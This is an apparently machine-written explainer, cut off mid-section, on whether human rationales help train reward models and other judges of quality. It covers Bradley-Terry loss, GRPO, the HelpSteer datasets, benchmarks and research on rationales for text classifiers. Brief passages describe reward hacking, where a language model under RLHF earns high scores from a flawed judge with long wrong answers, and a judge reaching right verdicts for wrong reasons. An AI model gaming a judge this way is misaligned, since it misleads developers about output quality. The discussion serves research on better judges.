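# Do human rationales help or hurt models that learn to judge quality?

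## What are human rationales, and how does a model learn to judge quality?

A human rationale is the reason a person gives for a judgment, such as why one answer to a question is better than another. Machine learning researchers collect rationales because many models learn what good work looks like from people's judgments, and a person who has just made a judgment can usually add a sentence explaining it. Much of the interest concerns judges, models that assess the quality of an output, most often text written by another model. Developers use judges to train and compare language models.

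*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example in its annotator instructions. The prompt asks for a list of four actions that increase the emission of oxygen, marked with lower-case letters starting from d. Response 1 lists planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants, marked d to g. Response 2 uses capital letters, and two of its four entries are respiration and exercise, which use up oxygen. Response 1 is labeled much better. The rationale is essentially that Response 2 does not follow the request for lower-case markers and has "incorrect facts about respiration".

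A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label showing which one people preferred. Developers have long trained judges on the labels alone, often with good results. It is unclear whether training on the rationales as well makes a judge more accurate, or whether writing them wastes annotators' time and can even make the judge worse. Published results conflict, and much depends on how the rationales are used in training.

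### Free text, highlights and rubrics

The reason in the oxygen example is a free-text rationale, written in ordinary sentences. Much early work on text classifiers relied on highlight rationales, for which the annotator marks the words in the input that support the label, such as "dull" and "an hour too long" in a hostile film review. Marking is quick, and a program can easily compare the marked words with the words that influence a model. But an annotator who marked the capital D in Response 2 couldn't use the highlight to show how that letter relates to an instruction in the prompt, which is where the fault lies. And when a response leaves something out, there are no words to mark.

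Rationales also differ from rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria set before anyone sees the responses and applied to every item. The rubric Wang and colleagues gave their annotators puts following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, with the shorter answer winning if all else is equal. It counts a format that the prompt explicitly requests as an instruction, which is why the capital letters matter so much in the oxygen example. A rationale is written after reading the responses and applies to a single pair. It gives the criterion that decided the comparison and the evidence for it, and may include a reason that no rubric lists.

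The reason an annotator writes down may not be the reason for their judgment. Faithfulness is how far a stated rationale reflects what actually produced the judgment, whether a person or a model made it. Another problem is label leakage, where the rationale reveals the answer. Most free-text rationales for preference pairs contain a phrase like "Response 1 is better", so a model that receives the rationale as input can copy the answer without assessing either response.

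### Scalar reward models

Judges have their largest influence in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model produces answers, a judge scores them, and a developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Any fault in the judge therefore affects the language model. If the judge gives high scores to long answers regardless of content, the language model learns to produce longer answers.

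The usual judge for this purpose is a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number for each response. Wang and colleagues built theirs by adding one linear layer to the end of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. The layer converts the network's internal representation of the response's final token (a word or piece of a word) into a score.

Preference pairs contain no such scores, only choices, so training needs a formula that connects the two. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons, supplies it. If the judge gives response A the score a and response B the score b, the model puts the probability that people prefer A at

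P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The judge's probability that people prefer A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the response people chose, which is 0.20 if they chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. Training then shifts the scores to reduce the loss, in proportion to the probability that the judge gave to the other response. That probability is 0.18 if people chose A and 0.82 if they chose B, so a pair that the judge already ranks correctly changes the judge little.

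Wang and colleagues asked annotators to record how strong each preference was, with 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. They tried two ways of using that number in training. The first subtracts it from the score gap before computing the probability, so strong preferences require a wider gap. With a gap of 1.5 and a strength of 3, this raises the loss from 0.20 to 1.70. The second multiplies the loss by the strength, giving 0.60, so a strong preference counts like several ordinary ones. When they trained from scratch, overall accuracy on their benchmark was 91.5% with or without the subtraction, but multiplication raised it to 92.7%. They picked each model's best checkpoint by its score on that same benchmark, so a difference of about a point deserves some caution. Still, the same information didn't improve accuracy in one form and apparently did in another, so the results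 of any experiment with rationales may also depend on how the model uses them.

A score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained gave the benchmark's responses scores ranging from −33.5 to 2.7. The Bradley-Terry formula also has no term for rationales, so a developer who wants a scalar reward model to learn from them has to include them another way, for instance as additional input.

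### Judges that write out a rationale

A generative judge, also called a generative reward model, writes a rationale and then a verdict, which is its final choice or score. It is an ordinary language model that takes the prompt and the responses as input, so it can learn directly from the text of human rationales. It is slower than a scalar reward model. Wang and colleagues estimate that a scalar reward model needs about as much computing per response as generating a single token, whereas a generative judge can need to generate hundreds.

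Training by imitation teaches the model to reproduce the human rationale. Wang and colleagues showed the model a prompt, two responses and a question asking which was better, and trained it to produce an annotator's explanation followed by a sentence such as "Response 1 is better". At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the person wrote, summed over the whole text. Every token has equal weight, so in a hundred-word rationale the verdict makes up a small part of the loss, and training mostly pushes the model to match the annotator's phrasing. About 85% of the annotators' rationales stated the preference first and then explained it, but Wang and colleagues moved the preference to the end, as is usual with generative judges.

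Outcome-only training uses no human rationale. The judge generates its own, and the training program rewards it for the right verdict and ignores the rest. Since there is no fixed text to copy, this requires reinforcement learning, and a common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. In its simplest form, the judge produces several judgments of the same preference pair. Each one earns a reward, here 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. The program then computes for each judgment

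advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Take four judgments of which three are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right judgment gets +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If only one of the four is right, it gets +1.73 and the others −0.58 each: a rare success on a hard pair counts for more than a routine success on an easy one. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the pair has no effect. (The full method also limits how far one update can move the model.)

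The advantage applies to the whole judgment, including the rationale. In the oxygen example, a judgment that favors Response 1 because that response mentions trees first earns the same reward as one that cites the capital letters and the error about respiration. Researchers call a right verdict with a wrong or irrelevant rationale "spurious correctness", and with only two possible verdicts, guessing will often produce it. One possible remedy is to compare the judge's rationale with a reference rationale, which the researchers treat as correct. Human rationales are an obvious source of reference rationales.

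### The HelpSteer data

Most of the direct evidence on human rationales and judges comes from two datasets by the chip company Nvidia. One is HelpSteer2-Preference, which Wang and colleagues describe as the first open preference dataset on general topics to include human-written reasons. The data vendor Scale AI sent each item to three to five annotators, who worked independently. They either chose one of six graded preferences, with no option for a tie, or declared both responses invalid.

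The annotators often disagreed. Their raw preferences had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest annotations for each item, dropped the 10% of items where even those were far apart, and dropped a further 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement to 0.878. Each pair's label is a consensus, but rationales written by different people can't be averaged, so for experiments that needed one rationale per item, Wang and colleagues chose it at random from the annotators whose own preference matched the consensus.

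The annotators wrote in a free-text box with very little guidance. Their rationales average 483 characters, or about four sentences. Nearly all (98%) mention both responses, but only 53% contain the word "because". About 8% never say which response is better, and some of these are closer to critiques, which are written assessments of a response's strengths and faults. Wang and colleagues left that 8% out. They used a language model to classify what the rationales discuss, and it found helpfulness in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4% and complexity in only 8%. Some reasons are thin, as in another example from the guidelines, where one of two short answers on renewable energy is better merely "given its additional information about transition to renewable sources".

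The second dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is larger, with 40,476 items, and its annotators were more specialized. Each item again had three to five annotators, drawn from a pool of over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Those who assessed science and engineering items held relevant degrees, those who assessed code had worked as software engineers, and a separate vendor, Translated, recruited fluent speakers for items in 13 languages other than English. Annotators could search the internet but could not use language models. This time the instructions limited the rationale to one or two sentences, and the average length fell to about 215 characters. Because rationale length, annotator expertise and subject matter all differ between the two datasets, a difference in experimental results cannot easily be attributed to any one of them.

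### Benchmarks, and a task without an answer key

Three benchmarks recur in this research. Each measures how often the judge picks the response known to be better from a pair, so guessing scores about 50%.

- RewardBench tests whether a judge prefers the better response across 2,985 items in ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code.
- RM-Bench covers similar ground but tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and resists being swayed by style.
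- JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one on hard questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

In 2025 Wang and colleagues chose not to use RewardBench because the top models already exceeded 95% and because formatting reveals the answer to some items. In many mathematics items, only the preferred response puts its result in a box. Wang and colleagues' best scalar reward models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above earlier ones. The mathematics, code and safety items are also out-of-distribution for a judge trained only on HelpSteer2-Preference, which covers general topics. They differ in kind from its training data, so a method may do well on ordinary chat and badly on them.

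All these benchmarks depend on somebody knowing the right answer, but some of the judgments developers most want help with have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests one such judgment, which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. If AI systems are to do more of that research, something has to tell the promising ideas from the weak ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

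Researchers from outside the discussion agreed with those labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any other model from chance. Because there were so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten points. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues point out that both were at the frontier on general benchmarks for AI agents.

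The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. On LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had revised their judgments after talking and the models had not. One of the authors replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The effect of the discussion is also uncertain. Across all confidence levels, agreement with outside researchers on proposals for the same question fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after. It rose only for judgments the researchers called strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and those figures rest on fewer than 80 comparisons each.

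Baig and colleagues also asked the models to justify each judgment in about a hundred words, which offered some clues to their failures. Under the rubric, judges were not supposed to dwell on how well a proposal answered the research question. Yet, based on the justifications, this seemed to drive 42% of predictions when both proposals addressed the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question from the input raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Giving the models examples of the researchers' preferences and comments helped some models but not others, and in their justifications they often fell back on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

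## Why might a reason teach a model more than a label?

A preference label records which of two responses an annotator preferred, so it carries at most one bit of information, the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. It carries less when one answer is more likely from the start. In a dataset where 92% of the examples are negative, the average label carries 0.4 bits. Finding the right rule among a thousand candidates takes at least ten labels, even if each label eliminates half of the remaining candidates. The annotator has to read a prompt and two long responses for each label. Writing down the reason takes little further reading, and one sentence can rule out many more candidates than a label can.

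A long rationale isn't necessarily informative, though. Much of the difference between sentences is wording, and a reason helps the model only to the extent that it excludes rules that are consistent with the label.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose that the longer response is also the more correct one in 95% of a dataset's pairs, and that annotators always choose the more correct one. A model initially gives equal probability to two rules, "prefer the longer response" and "prefer the more correct response". Both rules predict the same label except on the 5% of pairs where the shorter response is more correct, so only those labels show which rule is right. On average, a label therefore provides 0.05 bits of information about which rule is right. There is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that the first 20 pairs include none that distinguish the rules, and the model needs 59 pairs for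 a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Careless annotation slows this down further. If annotators pick the wrong response in one pair out of ten, a single pair on which the two rules disagree makes the correctness rule only nine times as likely as the length rule. A second such pair that also favors correctness raises this to 81 times, but it takes 40 pairs on average to find two on which the rules disagree.

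Suppose an annotator adds a reason to one ordinary pair: "Response 2 gives the wrong year for the treaty." The reason is about a factual error, not length, so it supports the correctness rule even though both rules predict the same label for that pair. This one rationale gives the learner as much evidence as twenty or more labels, but only if the learner can connect a remark about a treaty with correctness in general and the annotator wrote down the reason that actually decided the label.

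A bad reason can influence a learner just as quickly as a good one. Suppose another annotator picks the same response and writes, "Response 1 is longer and goes into more detail". The label is still right, but a learner that relies on this rationale will pick the longer response every time and be wrong in 5% of pairs. It would still score 95% on a test set with the same mix of pairs. The harm appears during RLHF, when a language model can earn high scores by producing long wrong answers that were rare in the judge's training data. A learner trained on labels alone would eventually see pairs that contradict the length rule. Whether those pairs can correct a misleading rationale depends on how much weight training gives to labels and to rationales.

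### Turning rationales into labeling rules

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) started from the argument that a yes-or-no label gives a model only one bit of information. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* introduces their system, BabbleLabble, which turns each rationale into a rule and applies the rule to thousands of unlabeled examples. They tested it on three tasks: deciding from a sentence whether two people are married, whether a chemical causes a disease, and whether a kinase (a type of enzyme) acts on a protein. In the marriage task, an annotator might label a sentence as true because the phrase "her husband" appears within three words of the second person's name.

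A parser with 200 hand-written templates translates that reason into small programs, each of which labels a sentence true or false or abstains. Because English is ambiguous, one rationale can yield several programs, most of them wrong. Filters then discard programs that mislabel the sentence the annotator was explaining, give every sentence the same label, or duplicate another program. In the marriage task, 30 rationales produced 156 programs, and 10% of them matched what the annotator meant. Filtering left 19 programs, of which 84% matched. A statistical model then estimates each program's accuracy from its agreements and conflicts with the others, and combines their votes into a probable label for each unlabeled sentence. An ordinary classifier trains on those labels.

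Hancock and colleagues measured success by F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. On a scale of 0 to 100, the results were:

| Task | 30 rationales | 30 labels | Larger sets of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 50.1 | 15.5 | 41.8 with 3,000; 55.0 with 10,000 |
| Disease | 42.3 | 32.1 | 41.9 with 1,000; 44.5 with 3,000 |
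| Protein | 47.3 | 39.3 | 46.8 with 150; 57.6 with 1,000 |

Hancock and colleagues describe this as reaching comparable F1 scores 5 to 100 times faster. That factor is based on the number of inputs, but 30 rationales took annotators as long as 60 labels. Measured by time, rationales were about 2.5 times faster for proteins, 17 times for diseases and 50 times for marriages. The disease result deserves less weight than the others because a classifier that called every sentence positive would score about 37 on that test, and because the rationales came from a person who translated existing programs into English, not from annotators explaining new judgments.

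Most of the gain came from the unlabeled sentences, over 22,000 of them in the marriage task. When the programs served only as extra features for a classifier trained on the labeled examples, average F1 fell from 46.6 to 37.1. The labels mattered too, because the filters used them to check the rationales. Removing the filters lowered the average from 46.6 to 31.2. Replacing the crude parser with a perfect one raised the average only from 46.6 to 46.8.

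Annotators could name a useful cue and still get the rule wrong. One wrote that two people were married because "husband" came right before the first person's name. Parsed correctly, that rule was 13.6% accurate, while a randomly altered version that used the second person's name instead was 66.2% accurate. Once labels were plentiful, they worked better than rationales in all three tasks. This method is also less suited to judging the quality of an answer, since a complaint that a response is evasive can't be turned into a rule about where words appear.

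### Targets, inputs and priors

BabbleLabble is one of several ways to put a rationale into training. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, fit them all into one framework. Training looks for the model parameters θ that are most probable given the inputs X and the labels Y. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The term p(Y | X, θ) measures how well the parameters predict the labels, and p(θ), the prior, how plausible they were before any labels arrived. A rationale can therefore enter as part of the target Y, as part of the input X, or through the prior.

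When the rationale e is a target, the model must produce it along with the label y, so training raises p(y, e | x, θ). A model that reads "her husband died in 1995" would have to output both the relation "spouse" and the reason for it. A generative judge trained to imitate human rationales learns this way. Hase and Bansal knew of no experiment in which using free-text rationales as targets had raised accuracy on the task itself. They found it surprising, and possibly concerning, that a model could learn to write coherent reasons without any effect on its answers.

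As an input, the rationale joins the text the model reads before it predicts, which gives p(y | x, e, θ). One of Hase and Bansal's examples asks how many hours it takes to travel from Addis Ababa to Dessie. The rationale gives the distance by road, 400 km, and a typical speed by car, so the model learns both a fact and that the question is about driving. Often nobody has written a rationale for the input at hand. The framework then treats it as an unknown Z and averages over the possibilities:

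p(θ | X, Y) ∝ ∫ p(Y | Z, X, θ) · p(Z | X) · p(θ) dZ

Here p(Z | X) is the weight that each possible rationale receives for this input.

A rationale used as a prior changes which parameters count as plausible. Hase and Bansal write this as p(θ | e) = I(e), where the interpretation I is a procedure for translating the rationale e into a constraint on the model. If an annotator highlights "dull" in a film review, the interpretation might be that the classifier should give that word a large weight. Hase and Bansal put BabbleLabble in this group because its machine-made labels reflect a belief about which rules are right, and its parser is the interpretation.

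The same information can often play more than one of these parts. Suppose y rises with one variable, and a second, yes-or-no variable determines how steeply. A statistician can give a regression model the second variable as an input, or use it to set the prior on the slope, and get equally good predictions. With rationales, the choice depends on which form the model can learn to use and whether the rationale will exist when the model has to predict.

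### Label leakage

Using rationales as inputs causes label leakage. Once the model can copy the label from each example's rationale, the training loss falls almost to zero, leaving little training signal for learning from the responses. Without a rationale at test time, the model can't copy the label and hasn't learned to judge the responses. If the developer also supplies human rationales at test time, accuracy will be high, but only because a person has already judged the responses. Hase and Bansal warn that the benefit of human labeling can then be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

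A rationale can still reveal the label after phrases like "Response 1 is better" are deleted. For example, "Response 2 lists respiration as a source of oxygen" shows that Response 2 lost by pointing out its error. In e-SNLI, a dataset of written explanations for whether one sentence follows from another, the structure of the explanation is often enough to infer the label.

When a generative judge learns to imitate a human rationale followed by a verdict, it predicts each token given the human's preceding text. The rationale usually reveals the verdict before the judge has to predict it, so training on the verdict teaches the judge little about the two responses. It mostly learns to make its verdict agree with the preceding rationale. Anything it learns about judging has to come from the rationale tokens, where it must predict which faults the annotator will mention.

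### Retrieving reasons from other examples

Hase and Bansal avoided leakage by giving the model only rationales written for other examples. A retriever converts the new input and every stored rationale into vectors, and ranks the rationales by how well the vectors match. The model reads the input together with the best matches and predicts a label. With several matches, it averages the predictions according to the retriever's weights:

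p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, e) · p(e | x)

One experiment used an artificial task to test when rationales help. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one number appears more often than another. The start of the sequence determines which two numbers to compare. In one example, the index number 962 points to the numbers 80, 40, 17 and 27. The next entry, a 1, means that the first two are compared, so the label is 1 if there are more 80s than 40s. The rationale lists the index and the four numbers. The training set had 5,000 sequences and 500 index values, with only ten sequences for each value.

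Without rationales, the language model RoBERTa stayed below 65% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%. With retrieved rationales, its accuracy rose above 95%, reaching 98% in the main version of the experiment. Training on ten times as many sequences without rationales raised accuracy only to 87%. Even when each rationale contained only half of the needed numbers, the model could exceed 90% by combining several rationales.

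Another test resembles the example of length and correctness. The four numbers allow two comparisons, one that determines the label and one that is a distraction. In one version, the two comparisons always agreed during training. Rationales then failed to steer the model toward the right comparison, even with ideal retrieval, and it scored around 75% on test sequences where the two could disagree. When they agreed only half the time during training, a rationale with all four numbers raised accuracy above 99%, but one with just the two numbers that mattered left it near 75%. The shorter rationale is clearer to a person, but the model received it as two extra numbers at the end of a list, with no indication of what they were for. So a learner can use a reason to distinguish two rules immediately only if it already knows how to interpret the reason or has enough varied examples to learn how.

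On three existing datasets of real text, retrieval brought no significant gain. With full training sets, accuracy went from 91.06% to 91.41% on e-SNLI, from 76.94% to 76.91% on SemEval and from 88.29% to 88.59% on TACRED. The task in SemEval and TACRED is to identify the relation between two phrases in a sentence. Results with smaller training sets were similar. By contrast, doubling TACRED's training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples added 1.3 points without any rationales. Given the margins of error, the real gain from retrieval could be about one point, or two on SemEval. The relation datasets were also a weak test, because they had only 203 and 169 rationales for thousands of training examples.

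From the contrast, Hase and Bansal infer six preconditions:

1. The rationale helps the model work out something relevant that it cannot infer as well from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature links a new input to the rationales that bear on it. In the artificial task this is the index number, and removing it cut accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%.
3. Rationales written for one example are informative about the labels of others.
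4. The model knows how to interpret the rationales, or can learn to from the data.
5. The classifier is reasonably good before the retriever starts to train.
6. The retriever is reasonably good before the classifier starts to train. Training both from the beginning failed, as did starting with a retriever that had no practice in comparing sentences.

Only the first of the six conditions concerns whether a rationale can help at all. The others are conditions for retrieval to work, and Hase and Bansal did not establish which of the six their real datasets violated. For judges of quality, relevance across examples seems the hardest to meet. An annotator's remark that respiration uses up oxygen helps in judging other answers about oxygen and very little else. A complaint about capital letters could apply to thousands of pairs, but only if the model infers the general rule that a response should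 follow the requested format.

### Comments that exist only in training

Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed "learning using privileged information", in which a teacher supplies explanations, comments or comparisons with the training examples but is absent at test time. The learner gets triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is the teacher's comment, instead of pairs (x, y), and must learn a rule that uses x alone. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of biopsy images. A pathologist has described each training image in words, but surgeons need a quick classification of new images without consulting the pathologist.

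The mathematical case rests on the support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes with as wide a margin as possible. For each training example, with label y of +1 or −1, it requires

y(w · z + b) ≥ 1 − ξ

where z is a transformed version of the input, w and b define the boundary, and the slack ξ is the amount by which the example may miss the margin. If a clean boundary exists, every slack is zero, and the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples n grows. If the classes overlap, the algorithm must estimate a slack for every example as well as the boundary, and the bound shrinks only as 1/√n. According to Vapnik and Izmailov, the same guarantee then takes 100,000 examples instead of 320.

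Vapnik and Vashist proved that a teacher who supplied the correct slacks would restore the fast rate. No real teacher knows the slacks, but a teacher's comment may indicate which examples are hard. The SVM+ algorithm therefore estimates each slack as a linear function of the comment, ξ = w* · z* + b*, where z* is the comment in numerical form. If the pathologist writes that an image shows small clusters of unclear origin, SVM+ can learn to allow that image a large slack instead of bending the boundary to fit it.

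In the best-known experiment, described in Nautilus' *Teaching Me Softly*, Vapnik asked Natalia Pavlovich, a professor of Russian poetry, to describe 100 handwritten fives and eights in poems. She wrote of one five, "He is running. He is flying. He is looking ahead." Pavlovich graded each digit on 21 attributes drawn from the poems, such as aggressiveness from 0 to 2 and stability from 0 to 3, and the algorithm received these grades as privileged information instead of the poems themselves. The classifier learned from images of 10 by 10 pixels and needed fewer of them when it had the grades. A second set of descriptions, based on yin and yang, worked about equally well.

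Nautilus puts the saving at 300 examples instead of 100,000. That is almost certainly the theoretical comparison, since the experiment had only 100 described digits to train on. Vapnik's slides, *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*, use 320 and 100,000 to illustrate the two rates. The slides also report large measured gains from a quite different kind of comment, the three-dimensional structures of proteins. When these served as privileged information for classifying the proteins' amino-acid sequences, errors fell at least 2.5-fold in 22 of 77 comparisons and did not fall in 11.

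Much of a comment's meaning may never reach the classifier. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, proved that an ordinary support vector machine can reproduce any SVM+ solution if each training example has a suitable weight. A poem's effect through SVM+ therefore amounts to one number per digit, however rich the poem is. The HelpSteer2 experiments used the same kind of weighting when they multiplied the loss by the strength of a preference, which helped. Lapin and colleagues then asked three people to rate, on a five-point scale, how clearly each of the 100 digits was a five or an eight, and turned the average ratings into weights. This helped with small training sets but less with larger ones. After they added slightly shifted copies of each digit to the data, the ratings did as well as or better than plain labels at every training set size. They also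 came fairly close to the poems, so quick confidence ratings provided much of the benefit of the professor's descriptions.

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, are more skeptical. They reexamined newer methods, including one in which a teacher model with access to the privileged information makes predictions and a student model without access learns to match them. (Self-distillation with rationales uses one model in both roles.) In an artificial task where the privileged information was each example's exact distance from the true boundary, the student reached 95% accuracy with 200 examples, against 87% for a model trained on labels alone. The label-only model reached 92% with 500 examples and 94% with 1,000, and the gap was gone at 2,000. Other published gains disappeared when they compared against an ordinary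 model trained for longer or a model given a constant in place of the privileged information. They found no gain on four real datasets. None of these experiments used free-text rationales for preferences, but they give reason to expect the largest benefit when labels are few, and to check whether a meaningless comment would produce the same gain.

### What theory says about feature feedback

Theorems about privileged information describe how fast errors shrink. In 2018, the computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta and co-authors began another body of theory, which counts the mistakes a learner makes when a teacher corrects it with reasons. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) describes a procedure in which the learner predicts a label for a new case and cites an earlier case with that label to justify the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the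 teacher gives the right label and one feature that distinguishes the two cases. For example, if the learner labels a dolphin a fish because an earlier halibut was one, the teacher could point out that halibut have gills and dolphins do not.

The theory assumes that all cases fall into m groups, unknown to the learner, and that the teacher's feature always separates one whole group from another. If the teacher makes no errors, the learner makes at most m² mistakes. The learner remembers one case per group, with a list of features that rule out members of other groups, and each mistake adds either a new remembered case or a new feature to a list. There are at most m remembered cases, and each needs at most m − 1 features, so the total is at most m + m(m − 1) = m². With 20 groups, the limit is 400 mistakes, regardless of how many features each case has.

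When a learner sees only labels, the number of mistakes it makes can grow with the number of features, though slowly in simple cases. If a single feature out of a million determines the label, an ideal learner that halves the candidates with each mistake needs about 20 mistakes to find it, because 2^20 is about a million. A teacher can identify the feature in one explanation by naming it. This advantage grows when the label depends on many features in combination, and few learners in practice come close to the ideal.

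Real teachers also make errors. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) proved limits for an imperfect annotator that still do not depend on the number of features. But *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) constructs a case in which a teacher allowed k exceptions can force the learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k + 1.

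The teacher in these proofs responds to the learner's own reason for a wrong answer, so every reason the teacher gives addresses an actual confusion. Annotators of preference pairs, however, write without knowing what the model already gets right, and may devote a whole rationale to a fault the model would have detected anyway. Their reasons are also not guaranteed to hold for a whole group of cases.

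### What a pretrained model may already know

Theories of this kind start with a learner that knows nothing about the subject, but a large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text. Hase and Bansal suggest that, for some tasks, people may not be able to tell it anything it doesn't already know or couldn't infer. In their artificial task, when there were only a few rules to learn and many sequences for each, the model learned as well from labels alone as it did when told the rule. Hase and Bansal expect models that store more knowledge to need fewer facts from rationales, but also to get better at interpreting them. Their experiments used RoBERTa, a 2019 model far smaller than today's judges, so both trends have had time to take effect.

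For judges, the objection applies more to some reasons than to others. A current model very probably knows that respiration consumes oxygen, but it cannot know in advance that a particular group of annotators cares more about a requested format than about an extra fact, or how they choose between a complete answer and a short one. If the objection is right, rationales that supply facts should add little for a strong model, while those that explain the annotators' standards could still be useful.

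An experimenter could test this by training judges of increasing size on the same pairs, with and without human rationales. If redundancy is the problem, the gain from rationales should shrink as the judges get larger. Another comparison would replace each human rationale with one the judge writes after seeing the correct label. Equal gains from both would mean that the human text added nothing beyond the label. Shuffling rationales between pairs is a useful control because it preserves their vocabulary and length but breaks their connection to the pair. The cleanest test would use a standard that no model could have seen in pretraining, such as an arbitrary house rule for ranking reports, and check whether judges learn the rule faster from rationales that mention it than from labels that merely follow it.

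The judgments of research proposals in *TASTE* come close to such a case. The models' near-chance scores suggest that most did not already know the researchers' standard, yet the researchers' examples and comments helped only some of them. That help is unlikely to have been redundant for the rest. They more likely had trouble working out what a comment on one proposal implied for the next.

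## Did written explanations make text classifiers more accurate or more robust?

Researchers tried human rationales on text classifiers before they tried them on models that judge quality. A text classifier sorts texts into a few fixed categories, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether one sentence follows from another. Such tasks have agreed answers, so experimenters can measure fairly precisely what a rationale adds to a label. Most of these experiments date from 2007 to 2023, and the earliest used highlights.

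### Highlighted evidence

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with film reviews that already had labels. One of the three researchers went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted the phrases that would persuade a reader to see or avoid the film, between eight and nine per review on average. Their classifier was a support vector machine whose only input was which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks a review contained.

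To teach it from highlights, they made altered copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. For a positive review x and an altered copy v, the requirement is

w · x − w · v ≥ μ

where w holds the weight of every word and μ is the minimum gap. The two versions differ only in the deleted words, so the constraint pushes the classifier to give those words weight in favor of the positive label. For negative reviews the sign is reversed. As with ordinary examples, the classifier can miss a constraint at a cost.

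With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. The test reviews had no highlights, so the classifier itself had improved. Highlighting only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%, nearly the full benefit.

Zaidan and colleagues also timed four annotators. For three of them, labeling and highlighting a review took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as labeling alone. The fourth took 4.5 times as long. If highlighting doubles the time per review, 800 highlighted reviews take as long as 1,600 plain labels. The highlighted reviews gave slightly better accuracy, 89.3% against 88.5%, but that is a difference of only one or two reviews on a test set of 200. Highlighting 400 of the 800 gave 89.2% in about three quarters of the time, which looks like a better use of annotators' time. For the fourth annotator, though, 800 highlighted reviews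 would have taken as long as 3,600 plain labels.

The highlights were sometimes ambiguous. In four cases, one annotator marked a phrase as support for a positive verdict and another marked overlapping text as support for a negative one. One of these passages was about a film that comes together "even with its numerous flaws". A highlight shows where the evidence is but not how the annotator interpreted it. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, tried to recover some of that interpretation by modeling how an annotator who knew the right word weights would choose phrases to mark, so that a learner could infer the weights from the marks. The gain also may not have depended much on human insight, since *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reported that machine-made highlights were just as helpful.

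A word-counting classifier has to learn from its training data that "tedious" is a complaint. Later classifiers were built on pretrained language models, which already capture such meanings, and highlights helped them much less reliably. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on three tasks: judging whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right (MultiRC), whether a piece of Wikipedia text supports a claim (FEVER), and how two sentences relate (e-SNLI).

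Carton and colleagues first checked whether the highlights contained anything useful. When BERT saw only the text that people had marked, its accuracy on MultiRC rose from 68% to 74%. That requires a person to mark every test passage, so they trained one copy of BERT to select the words and a second copy to answer from the selection. The standard way to train the selector is to penalize every disagreement with the human highlights equally. This made the system worse than ordinary BERT on two of the three tasks:

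| Task | Labels only | Matching highlights word by word | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

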